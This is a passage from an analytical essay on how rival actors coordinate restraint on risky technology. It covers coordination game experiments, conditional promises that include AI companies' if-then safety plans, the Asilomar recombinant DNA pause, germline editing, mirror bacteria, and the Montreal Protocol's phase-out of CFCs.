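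The tipping share in this game is 0.5 × (1 − *b*/*p*), where *b* is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and *p* is the largest penalty. If the gain is 14% of the penalty, 43% of the group must switch before the rest want to follow. If it is 40% of the penalty, 30% is enough. The researchers ran nine versions with six groups each:

| Version | Tipping share | Groups that switched, out of 6 |
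|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 43% | 0 |
| Larger gain from switching | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 |
| Poll of the group's preferences | 43% | 5 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for early supporters of the winning colour | 43% | 3 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 |

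The poll didn't change anyone's payoffs, and the players already knew how fast preferences were shifting, so they can have learned only a little from it about what the others wanted. It probably worked by leading everyone to expect a change at the same moment. With faster feedback, fewer people tried to lead the change, because they quickly saw that most others were still choosing blue. Seeing what others do encourages restraint only if enough of them are restraining themselves.

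Even in groups that switched, most people who moved early would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. The game therefore reflects the cost of going first better than the naming experiment did. But it still lacks the temptation to free-ride, since a player who stayed with blue after the others had switched gained nothing by it.

### Promises that depend on others

An actor can avoid the risk of going first by promising to stop if the others stop. Such a promise is the private counterpart of a treaty's minimum participation clause.

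The promises have to take effect together. If each of ten companies promises to stop only after the other nine have stopped, none of them ever stops. The companies can solve this problem by agreeing that all ten promises take effect on the same date, once the tenth company has signed.

A conditional promise need not include everyone. Schelling distinguished a coalition large enough to benefit its own members from one large enough to draw in everybody else. With the penalty of 0.6 per member, six restrained actors gain 1 each, but a seventh does better by staying out, where it gets 2.4, than by joining, where it gets 2. If seven actors promise to hold back provided that six others do, all seven hold back, and the remaining three then do better by joining.

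A promise must bind more firmly when actors are more tempted to break it. In an assurance game, nobody wants to resume once enough others have stopped. Where actors benefit from free-riding, each signatory would like to break its promise while the others keep theirs, so each needs a way to check on the others. Schelling gave the example of people who may be willing to go unarmed if everyone else does, but who cannot tell whether others are carrying concealed weapons. Reliable checks could help even if nobody could ban the weapons.

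Vague conditions cause similar trouble. A company that says "We will stop if our competitors take comparable steps" can decide for itself which steps are comparable, and commercial pressure gives it a reason to decide that none are. Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of AI companies' if-then plans, in a standard format with dates, specific triggers and specific responses. Companies might also post bonds that they would forfeit if a trigger occurred and they failed to act. The registry could keep the plans confidential among the parties concerned, because only they need common knowledge of them.

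Making a commitment conditional on what others do can also weaken restraint. Mengesha notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. Such a clause keeps a careful company from losing ground to less careful competitors, but it also lets the least careful developer set the standard for the rest.

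A conditional promise never takes effect if it depends on an actor who will never join. A company that is sure one rival will refuse can therefore get credit for offering to stop "if everyone does" without giving anything up. Excluding the holdout from the condition makes the promise meaningful again, provided that the others' restraint still does some good without the holdout's. Schelling observed that if enough whalers hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers can gain by holding back. Likewise, the others' restraint does no good if one developer can cause the catastrophe alone.

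### The seven conditions

Some of the seven conditions that favour restraint change what actors gain or lose by holding back, and the others change what actors believe about the danger or about one another.

| Condition | What it means | Works mainly through |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted evidence | The actors agree that the danger is real and roughly where it begins | Beliefs |
| Few pivotal actors | Only a few could defeat the others' restraint by refusing | Both |
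| An affordable substitute | Actors can get much of the same benefit in a safer way | Payoffs |
| Visible compliance | Each actor can check whether the others are holding back | Beliefs |
| A penalty for refusing | Holding out costs an actor trade, money, customers or reputation | Payoffs |
| Compensation for losers | Those who gain from restraint pay those who lose most by it | Payoffs |
| A convener | A body, meeting or event lets each actor expect the others to move | Beliefs |

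Having few actors belongs in both groups because each actor has a larger stake in the result and fewer others whose behavior it has to predict. The remaining labels are approximate. Visible compliance, for example, also affects payoffs, because actors cannot punish a refusal they cannot detect.

This distinction helps explain why an attempt at restraint stalls. A meeting or a public poll may be enough if the actors would all hold back once they were sure the others would too. If each would rather continue even after everyone else had stopped, a convener can obtain pledges but has no way to enforce them.

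## Scientists restraining their own field: recombinant DNA

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of genetic experiment. Several were leaders in the research they wanted to delay. They could not enforce the request, but their colleagues generally followed it for seven months, until about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. Asilomar is one of six cases of self-governance that Loke found, and people who want to restrain other technologies often treat it as a model.

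Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the enzyme EcoRI, which a doctoral student isolated in 1972, made this easy. EcoRI cuts DNA, leaving "sticky" ends that attach to the ends of any other DNA cut the same way. A researcher can use it to splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA found in bacteria, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria then copy the gene as they multiply.

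### What the biologists feared

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so bacteria that escaped from the laboratory might carry tumour genes into people. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work.

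Others worried that the new methods would spread resistance to antibiotics or turn a harmless bacterium into one that made a toxin. Most researchers used a strain called K-12, which biologists generally believed could not survive outside the laboratory, but it might pass its plasmids to hardier strains before it died. Many of the researchers had trained as biochemists and knew little about handling dangerous microbes. They still moved cultures by sucking them into a glass tube, with only a plug of cotton to protect the mouth.

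There was little evidence of danger. About 100 scientists reviewed the risks of tumour viruses in January 1973 and found no proof that any of them caused cancer in humans. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, with no visible change in cancer rates.

### From a half-hour discussion to federal rules

The wider alarm began in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a private scientific meeting in New Hampshire. The biochemist Herbert Boyer described what the enzyme EcoRI could do, and someone remarked that scientists could now join any DNA they liked. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss the hazards. Those present voted to send a letter asking the US National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*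 (Peterson, 2010) reports that only a slim majority wanted to publish the letter. It appeared in *Science* that September.

The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for one day in April 1974. In a letter published that July with more signatures, they asked scientists to defer experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. They asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" a third and much larger category, joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, because the group disagreed about the danger. They also requested an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and an international meeting.

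That meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. By Peterson's count, 133 molecular biologists attended, 50 of them from outside the United States, along with 16 journalists and four lawyers. They disagreed sharply, and some feared that calling any experiment hazardous would turn the pause into a permanent ban. Berg later recalled that the debate changed when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and setting precautions to match.

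The organisers stayed up on the last night to draft a statement, and the participants approved it by a show of hands just before lunch. Only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment and a short list of experiments that scientists should continue to defer:

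| Level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves; air pressure that keeps microbes in; bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
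| High | Extending antibiotic resistance in the most virulent human pathogens | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste; rigorously tested bacteria |
| Deferred | Using toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes; growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products | No existing precautions were adequate |

The NIH committee adopted these recommendations as interim rules almost immediately, but the full guidelines took another 16 months. After the committee wrote a weaker draft in July 1975, Berg and others complained, and 48 biologists at a workshop signed a protest. The committee tightened the rules that December, and the NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

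Fredrickson became director of the NIH in July 1975. His *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* reports that by the spring of 1976 scientists were losing patience and the voluntary agreements were restraining them less. The agreements may not have lasted much longer without a funder to take them over.

The guidelines soon became looser. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), written for the Congressional Research Service, traces the changes. A revision that took effect at the start of 1979 exempted many experiments and relaxed the precautions for others. In 1981 the NIH exempted most work with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies. That year David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, proposed making all the guidelines voluntary. In 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

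### Why the scientists held back

A biologist who paused alone risked losing a discovery to a rival. If everyone paused, nobody faced that risk, so for many researchers the choice resembled an assurance game. The field was also small enough for its leading members to know one another. Only 143 people had registered for the Gordon Conference, and Berg could choose the participants at Asilomar from lists a few colleagues suggested.

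The people who called for the pause also committed to it themselves. Boyer and Cohen, who had developed the plasmid method together, both signed the letter. After reading it, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments he had already begun. Such promises required enough sacrifice to be believable, and they showed other scientists that the people best placed to get ahead were not using the pause to do so.

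*Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's journal all printed the letter. Their main contribution was common knowledge, since anyone who read the letter could assume that competitors had read it too. The journals also made secret cheating less attractive. Scientists get credit by publishing, so anyone who did a deferred experiment would have had to admit it or give up the credit.

Suppliers and funders strengthened the request. One company sent Singer's laboratory enzymes with a printed notice that buyers must not use them for the deferred experiments. Britain's Medical Research Council effectively banned the same work. The British public was already nervous because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people. After the NIH issued its guidelines, it could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them, but it had few staff to check compliance and relied heavily on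 university committees.

Scientists did not always follow written safety rules. Before Asilomar, the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis shared potentially hazardous hybrid viruses only with scientists who signed an agreement to take precautions, and several of them broke it. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, inadvertently violated the NIH guidelines while cloning the insulin gene. The team repeated the work with an approved plasmid, and the laboratory's directors announced the result without mentioning the violation.

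After putting off work, most researchers could do nearly all their experiments under graded containment if they accepted more expensive laboratories or weaker bacteria. The British biologist Sydney Brenner championed breeding bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and scientists working on one virus had a design for a safer version by the next morning. But the risk grades were largely guesses. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), by a group of radical scientists in Boston, objected that if the guesses were wrong, the supposedly safe experiments could be the most dangerous, since they had the fewest barriers.

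Finally, the scientists feared that others would write harsher rules. On the third evening at Asilomar, a law professor explained how courts could hold them liable for injuries and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their laboratories. According to Fredrickson, this made them more determined to show that they could finish what they had started.

### Cambridge and the companies

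The pause also attracted the political attention that the scientists had hoped to avoid. Bob Neer, a Cambridge, Massachusetts, resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day (2026) that people took the scientists' restraint as an admission that the work was dangerous. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. None passed, partly because scientists lobbied hard against them.

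Cambridge was home to both Harvard and MIT. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments at the second-highest containment level, P3, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that something like Frankenstein's monster might crawl out of it. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on work at the two highest levels. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the city extended it by another three months. The council also asked a panel of residents to study the matter. It included a physician, a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, but no research biologist.

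The panel met twice a week for four months, heard both sides much as a jury would, and unanimously recommended that the research continue under stricter rules. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reports that Vellucci still proposed a complete ban, which failed. The council then voted 9 to 0 for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the work. It also required laboratories to try to detect experimental bacteria in their workers' bodies, and banned the most hazardous experiments the NIH would have allowed. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

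Eight other cities and two states also passed laws. These differing laws gave universities and companies a reason to prefer one national standard, and Fredrickson considered the "Balkanization" of the research one of the most serious threats of the period.

Private companies were the largest gap in the national system, because the NIH could bind only the people it funded. Johnson reports that most companies chose to follow the guidelines. They also had a commercial reason to do so, because Joseph Califano, the US health secretary from 1977, instructed the Food and Drug Administration to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. But companies had no general duty to report their experiments, and a Senate bill to require such reports failed in 1980, so nobody could be sure how well they complied.

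When Cambridge extended its regulations in 1981, a councillor argued that private industry could not be left to regulate itself, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The rules for companies were stricter than those for universities, yet Biogen opened a laboratory there in 1983, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. The head of the city's biosafety committee believes that clear rules helped to attract them. Harvard and MIT must have attracted them too, so the growth is better evidence that the rules did little harm than that they helped.

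### How hard a test was it?

Downs and colleagues judge an agreement by how far it moves people from what they would otherwise have done. By that standard, the Asilomar case is mixed. The experiments would almost certainly have gone ahead in 1974 without the letter, so the pause changed what researchers did. But the general pause lasted only seven months, and most of the researchers lost time rather than a career or a business. The later rules were more burdensome. Berg had already spent tens of thousands of dollars adapting his laboratory and would have needed to spend more for some experiments. High-containment laboratories were so scarce that the strictest rules amounted to a temporary ban.

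Commercial pressure was also weak, because few people stood to lose large sums by waiting. The Asilomar organisers noted in their statement that the new techniques had no practical application yet. Only eight of the Gordon Conference registrants came from private industry. The US Supreme Court did not confirm that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms until 1980, after the most restrictive period had ended.

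Agreement was also easier because the organisers kept the agenda narrow. They left out biological weapons and the question of whether people should pursue genetic engineering at all. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who attended, complained that year that nobody had explicitly considered the broader social and ethical implications (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025, a French site critical of genetic engineering). The organisers had invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard biologist and member of Science for the People, but when he couldn't come, they refused to accept a younger member of the group in his place. In 1982 the NIH committee again declined to add a ban on weapons work to its guidelines, this time because it thought the 1972 international treaty already covered such work.

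The danger also proved much smaller than many had feared. Specialists in infectious disease concluded in 1977 that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ, and Cambridge Day reports that the research has caused no known public health crisis since. Nobody can therefore tell from this case whether voluntary restraint would have prevented a disaster, or whether the scientists would have maintained it if new evidence had shown that the danger was real and that avoiding it meant giving up the technique permanently.

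Defenders of Asilomar reply that this judges the participants by facts they didn't have. Fredrickson wanted critics to set aside the absence of accidents and the enormous benefits that followed, since nobody knew of either in 1975. On that view, the scientists did well because they slowed down when they were ignorant, paid for research into the risks and loosened the rules as they learned more. The organisers wrote that year that many of the hazards might prove less serious than they suspected. This is a good defence of the decision, but it does not make Asilomar stronger evidence about technologies whose dangers grow as people learn more.

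Peterson describes a similar defence of the narrow agenda. The leading researchers feared that arguing about the purpose of genetic engineering would delay the safety rules and leave the matter to politicians, who might impose sweeping restrictions that would be hard to reverse. They were probably right that a wider meeting would not have agreed in four days. But the narrow agenda meant that a small group decided which questions counted as safety questions, and people outside that group raised the others in Cambridge and in Congress.

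### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

Biologists have since tried to restrain two other lines of research, and each was harder than recombinant DNA in some way.

Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so that any resulting child can pass the change on. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington, chaired by Baltimore, said it would be irresponsible to use it to start a pregnancy before researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to protect them from HIV. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he planned, but none had made it public.

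Most biologists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019. That year 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for governments to commit to a moratorium, and a third summit in 2023 declared that such editing remained unacceptable for the time being. The norm survived the violation, and China added a criminal penalty to it. But one scientist with a willing clinic had been enough to break it. The need to publish had discouraged cheating in 1974, but it did not deter He, who wanted fame and could announce the result once the girls were born.

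Mirror bacteria would consist of molecules that are mirror images of those in natural organisms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that the viruses and other predators that limit natural bacteria might be unable to attack them. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the work. Some of these scientists had been working towards mirror cells. They thought the technology was at least ten years away, so researchers had to give up a prospect rather than a working method. Researchers could also still study mirror-image molecules for use in medicines.

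Stopping that early requires giving up little, but the restraint has to last much longer than the 1974 pause. The problem also resembles Hirshleifer's sea wall, since a single laboratory could create an organism that nobody could recall. The scientists who signed the warning cannot bind the people who will be able to build such an organism in the 2030s. In June 2026 Cambridge Day cited the warning, along with AI and gene editing, as a modern parallel to the city's dispute over recombinant DNA.

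Mirror life was also on the agenda when more than 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. The organisers had widened the programme to include biological weapons, AI and the release of engineered organisms into the environment. Participants drafted separate appeals, called "entreaties", rather than voting on a single statement. Each entreaty needed at least 30 authors or endorsers from the meeting, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Rice University, one of the organisers, published 27 of them, and MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar* lists mirror life and governance among their subjects.

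According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the entreaties serve as a reference for policymakers and scholars. The 1975 statement, by contrast, became a set of rules for federally funded laboratories almost at once. A wider agenda and a larger meeting answered some of the old criticisms but made a single binding agreement harder to reach. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that campaigners and academics still challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy and insisted that scientists must not regulate themselves.

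### Conditions before the pause

Two of the seven conditions were clearly present before the pause began in July 1974. The field had few pivotal actors, and it had conveners in the Gordon Conference and the National Academy. Two more were partly met. Compliance was partly visible because scientists had to publish to get credit, and researchers agreed that the danger was possible but not on how large it was or where it began. An affordable substitute, graded containment, arrived only at Asilomar. A formal penalty came only with the NIH rules, although fear of legislation and of damage to one's reputation may have partly served as a penalty earlier. Nobody compensated those who lost out from the pause, but their losses were small.

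## Cheap substitutes and trade rules: the ozone treaty

The makers and users of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had much more to lose than the biologists of 1974, who paused work that had no commercial use yet. When two chemists warned that year that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, manufacturers around the world were using the gases to cool refrigerators, blow plastic foam and propel sprays. American shoppers and companies gave up most spray cans containing CFCs within a few years, but progress then stalled for most of a decade. It resumed when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, a treaty every country has since joined. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reported that the world had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

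### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. CFCs contain carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn, poison people or react with much, which made them useful, but it also means that they survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in two steps:

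Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step turns an ozone molecule into ordinary oxygen. The second frees the chlorine atom to repeat the process, so a single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. The loss is worst over Antarctica in spring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, explains that a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air there that is cold enough for clouds to form, and that particles in these clouds help chlorine destroy ozone.

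CFCs last for decades and spread around the globe, so a tonne does the same damage wherever it is released. The danger therefore depends on the combined effort of all countries, which tempts each to free-ride on the others.

### What shoppers and companies did alone

In *Nature* in June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, though nobody had yet measured any loss. Spray cans became the target because they used more CFCs than any other product in the United States and were easy to do without. Shops already sold roll-on deodorants and pump sprays, and manufacturers could switch to propellants such as butane, which is flammable but cost less than CFCs. Sales of aerosol sprays fell before any law restricted them. In June 1975 the household products company S. C. Johnson announced that it would stop using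 CFCs, and Oregon passed the first state ban.

US federal agencies banned CFC propellants from all but essential products in 1978. The ban mattered globally because the United States had accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s, according to a figure cited in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007).

The campaign succeeded without a treaty because it required little of shoppers or manufacturers. Shoppers lost some convenience, and many manufacturers saved money on propellant. The remaining uses of CFCs were harder to give up. No cheap alternative was ready for refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam or cleaning electronics, and shoppers could not easily tell which factories had used CFCs to clean circuit boards.

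The evidence also seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but in 1984 it forecast only 2% to 4%. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, and the Reagan administration initially showed little interest in further rules.

Few other countries had copied the American ban. Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted sprays, but the European Community asked only for a 30% cut in the CFCs used in them, and it capped its producers' capacity at a level that still let them increase output. World production fell in the late 1970s, but other uses expanded, and by the mid-1980s it was back near its 1974 peak.

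### From a promise of research to a schedule of cuts

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs. They had tried to agree on cuts, but the United States and its allies wanted everyone to ban CFC sprays, while the European Community wanted everyone to cap production capacity. Each side was proposing a measure it had already adopted. The convention established regular meetings, and the governments agreed to keep negotiating under the UN Environment Programme.

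Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had dropped by about a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". The three researchers suspected CFCs, but scientists had not yet established the cause when governments met in Montreal in September 1987. The negotiators relied mainly on forecasts of gradual loss worldwide.

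The Montreal Protocol set a schedule for cutting CFCs, and later meetings tightened it:

| Meeting | Limits on CFCs in richer countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze in 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% cut from 1997, complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, complete phase-out by 1996 |

Countries had an incentive to stay outside the treaty because they would get a healthier ozone layer anyway, and their factories could sell CFCs to anyone who still wanted them. Each of the treaty's main provisions weakened that incentive.

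The Montreal Protocol had a minimum participation clause so that early joiners would not have to cut their use of ozone-depleting substances alone. The treaty would take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. The United States had proposed a threshold of 90%, but that would have let a single large consumer, such as Japan or the Soviet Union, block the treaty or demand concessions for joining. The Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, by which time its members accounted for more than 80% of consumption.

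The trade rules made it costly to stay out of the treaty. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and the treaty provided for later bans on importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. It also discouraged exports to non-members. The 1987 text, as published by FCDO (1990), Britain's foreign ministry, defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. From 1993 a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so any CFCs it sold them counted against its own allowance.

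As in the ten-actor model, the penalty for staying out grew with membership, because each new member left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. South Korea, which made its own CFCs and exported cars and appliances, joined in 1992, and scholars often cite it as a country that joined because of the trade rules. Members risked little by threatening such bans, because CFCs and the goods containing them made up a small part of world trade.

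Poorer countries needed a different offer. They had caused little of the damage, and many of their people were about to buy their first refrigerator. The treaty gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year an extra ten years to comply. They could keep using a limited amount during that time, but only countries that joined could be sure of a supply. The treaty delayed the cost of conversion but didn't provide money to cover it, and China and India stayed out.

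In London in 1990, members agreed to create a fund, now called the Multilateral Fund, to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. They promised $160 million over three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The heading of the treaty's Article 10 changed accordingly, from "Technical assistance" in the Ozone Secretariat's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* to "Financial mechanism" in the Secretariat's current version.

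Anyone thinking of building a CFC plant outside the treaty also had to expect its market to shrink, because members were likely to tighten the limits. Panels of scientists and engineers reviewed the evidence and the available substitutes at least every four years, and members could then speed up the cuts for chemicals already covered. The United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* explains that the faster cuts agreed at Copenhagen bound every member. A government could not keep the weaker schedule by declining to ratify the new one, although amendments that added new chemicals bound only the governments that ratified them.

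The trade rules did not stop smuggling. After rich countries phased out CFCs, criminals brought in cheap supplies from countries where production was still legal. The treaty's members responded in 1997 by requiring licences for imports and exports.

### Costs, benefits and DuPont

The economics were unusually favourable. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated that if the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still be $1,373 billion, more than 60 times the cost. By these figures, other countries' participation was worth another $2,200 billion to the United States, which helps explain why its diplomats worked so hard for a treaty.

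The estimates covered people living as late as 2165. Sunstein acknowledges that using a fairly low discount rate, which determines how much a future benefit counts today, may suggest some altruism towards future generations of Americans. A higher rate would have made the benefits much smaller, but they exceeded the costs by so much that the conclusion would probably have been the same.

The costs fell on a small number of chemical companies and their customers. Five companies made CFCs in the United States, and DuPont produced about half of the country's output and about a quarter of the world's. CFCs brought DuPont roughly $600 million in 1987, only about 2% of its revenue. It could lose the business without endangering the company, so it had much less reason to fight restrictions than a firm that made only CFCs would have had.

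DuPont had promised in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. For the next decade it argued that the evidence was not good enough. Its position began to change in September 1986, when it announced its support for international limits. By then a lawsuit from an environmental group had pressed the Environmental Protection Agency to decide whether to regulate further, and members of Congress were considering limits for the United States alone. American producers had already lost their spray-can market while their European rivals kept theirs, and an international rule, unlike a domestic one, would bind both.

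DuPont still resisted a complete halt. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a NASA-organised panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out its CFC production.

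DuPont also stood to gain from a switch to substitutes. These were harder to make than CFCs and sold for several times the price, so a company with a strong research department could expect less competition. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued that this advantage was central to DuPont's strategy. The timing counts against the suspicion, held by some Europeans at the time, that DuPont already had substitutes ready. The company had dropped its research for several years, said in 1986 that it would need about five more years, and was still opposing a phase-out three weeks before it announced one. DuPont seems to have expected to do well in a market for substitutes, but that market did not exist until governments promised to restrict the cheaper CFCs.

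### What made the treaty work

Scholars disagree about which of these influences mattered most. In *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas emphasised an "epistemic community" of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who shared a view of the problem and argued for controls from inside governments and the UN. DuPont's reversal within days of the 1988 scientific report supports his account. The years before the treaty fit it less well, because American and European officials had access to the same research but wanted different rules, and their differences closely matched the interests of their own producers.

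Sunstein argues that national self-interest explains the outcome. The United States and several other countries would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country did, and many cut them before they had to. Sunstein therefore denies that the problem was a true prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by not cutting. He argues that perceived costs and benefits also explain why the United States embraced the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto climate treaty.

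This explanation has critics. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), Reiner Grundmann, a professor of science and technology studies, disputed Sunstein's use of the ozone story as a lesson in cost-benefit analysis. Daniel Magraw, in a response printed with a shorter version of Sunstein's article, criticised such analysis as unreliable. The timing is also a problem for the explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency published its well-known figures after the United States had signed the treaty, although the president's Council of Economic Advisers had already concluded in 1987 that the benefits would far exceed the costs. And if restraint benefited the United States alone so much, self-interest does not explain why it did so little between 1978 and 1986. Wilson's imbalance between diffuse benefits and concentrated costs helps explain the delay, and scientists did much to overcome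 it.

Barrett gives more weight than Sunstein to the treaty's enforcement and to the danger of leakage, in which production moves to countries that have not agreed to cut it. *Climate change, ozone depletion and the New York Times* (2019), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, suggests how the two accounts fit together. Rich countries at high latitudes had begun to phase out the substances before the Protocol required it, but they needed an agreement to stop countries nearer the equator from taking the opportunity to start production. Self-interest can explain why the United States led, but the trade rules and the fund are a more convincing explanation for why China, India and South Korea followed, since those countries had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer and more to gain from cheap refrigerators.

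The size of each effect remains uncertain, because the trade rules, the fund and the new substitutes all arrived within a few years of each other. Nobody can observe how many countries would have joined without the threat of trade limits. Members almost never had to carry out that threat, which could mean that it worked very well or that it was unnecessary.

### How the atmosphere exposed illegal production

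The treaty's hardest known test came after the phase-out. Manufacturers had used CFC-11 mainly to blow insulating foam, and every country was supposed to have stopped making it for such purposes by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012. Countries were reporting almost no production, so someone was probably making the gas in secret.

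The researchers could detect this without entering a factory. CFC-11 has no natural source, mixes through the atmosphere and lasts about 50 years. Natural processes destroy roughly 2% of it each year. If nobody released any more, its concentration would fall at that rate, so researchers can estimate emissions from how much more slowly it falls. Old foam and equipment still leak CFC-11, but those leaks should shrink over time. Instead, after 2012 the concentration fell only about half as fast as in the previous decade. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. Changes in winds could explain some of the pattern but not all of it.

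Finding the source required measurements closer to it. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan that often receive air from China. In 2019 they attributed 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted to using CFC-11 and said it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives.

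The Chinese government inspected foam factories and shut illegal plants. Two studies in *Nature* in 2021 found that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level by 2019, and that global emissions had dropped by about a quarter in a year. The treaty's other members had not cut off trade with China. Exposure and pressure from those members seem to have been enough, perhaps because the offenders were small foam businesses whose profits mattered little to the Chinese state. A government protecting a major national industry might have responded differently.

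Detection was still slow and incomplete. The public report came about six years after the increase began, and nobody has firmly traced the rest of the increase, because few monitoring stations are close enough to other industrial regions. Much of the illegal gas is still inside foam in buildings and will escape over the coming decades.

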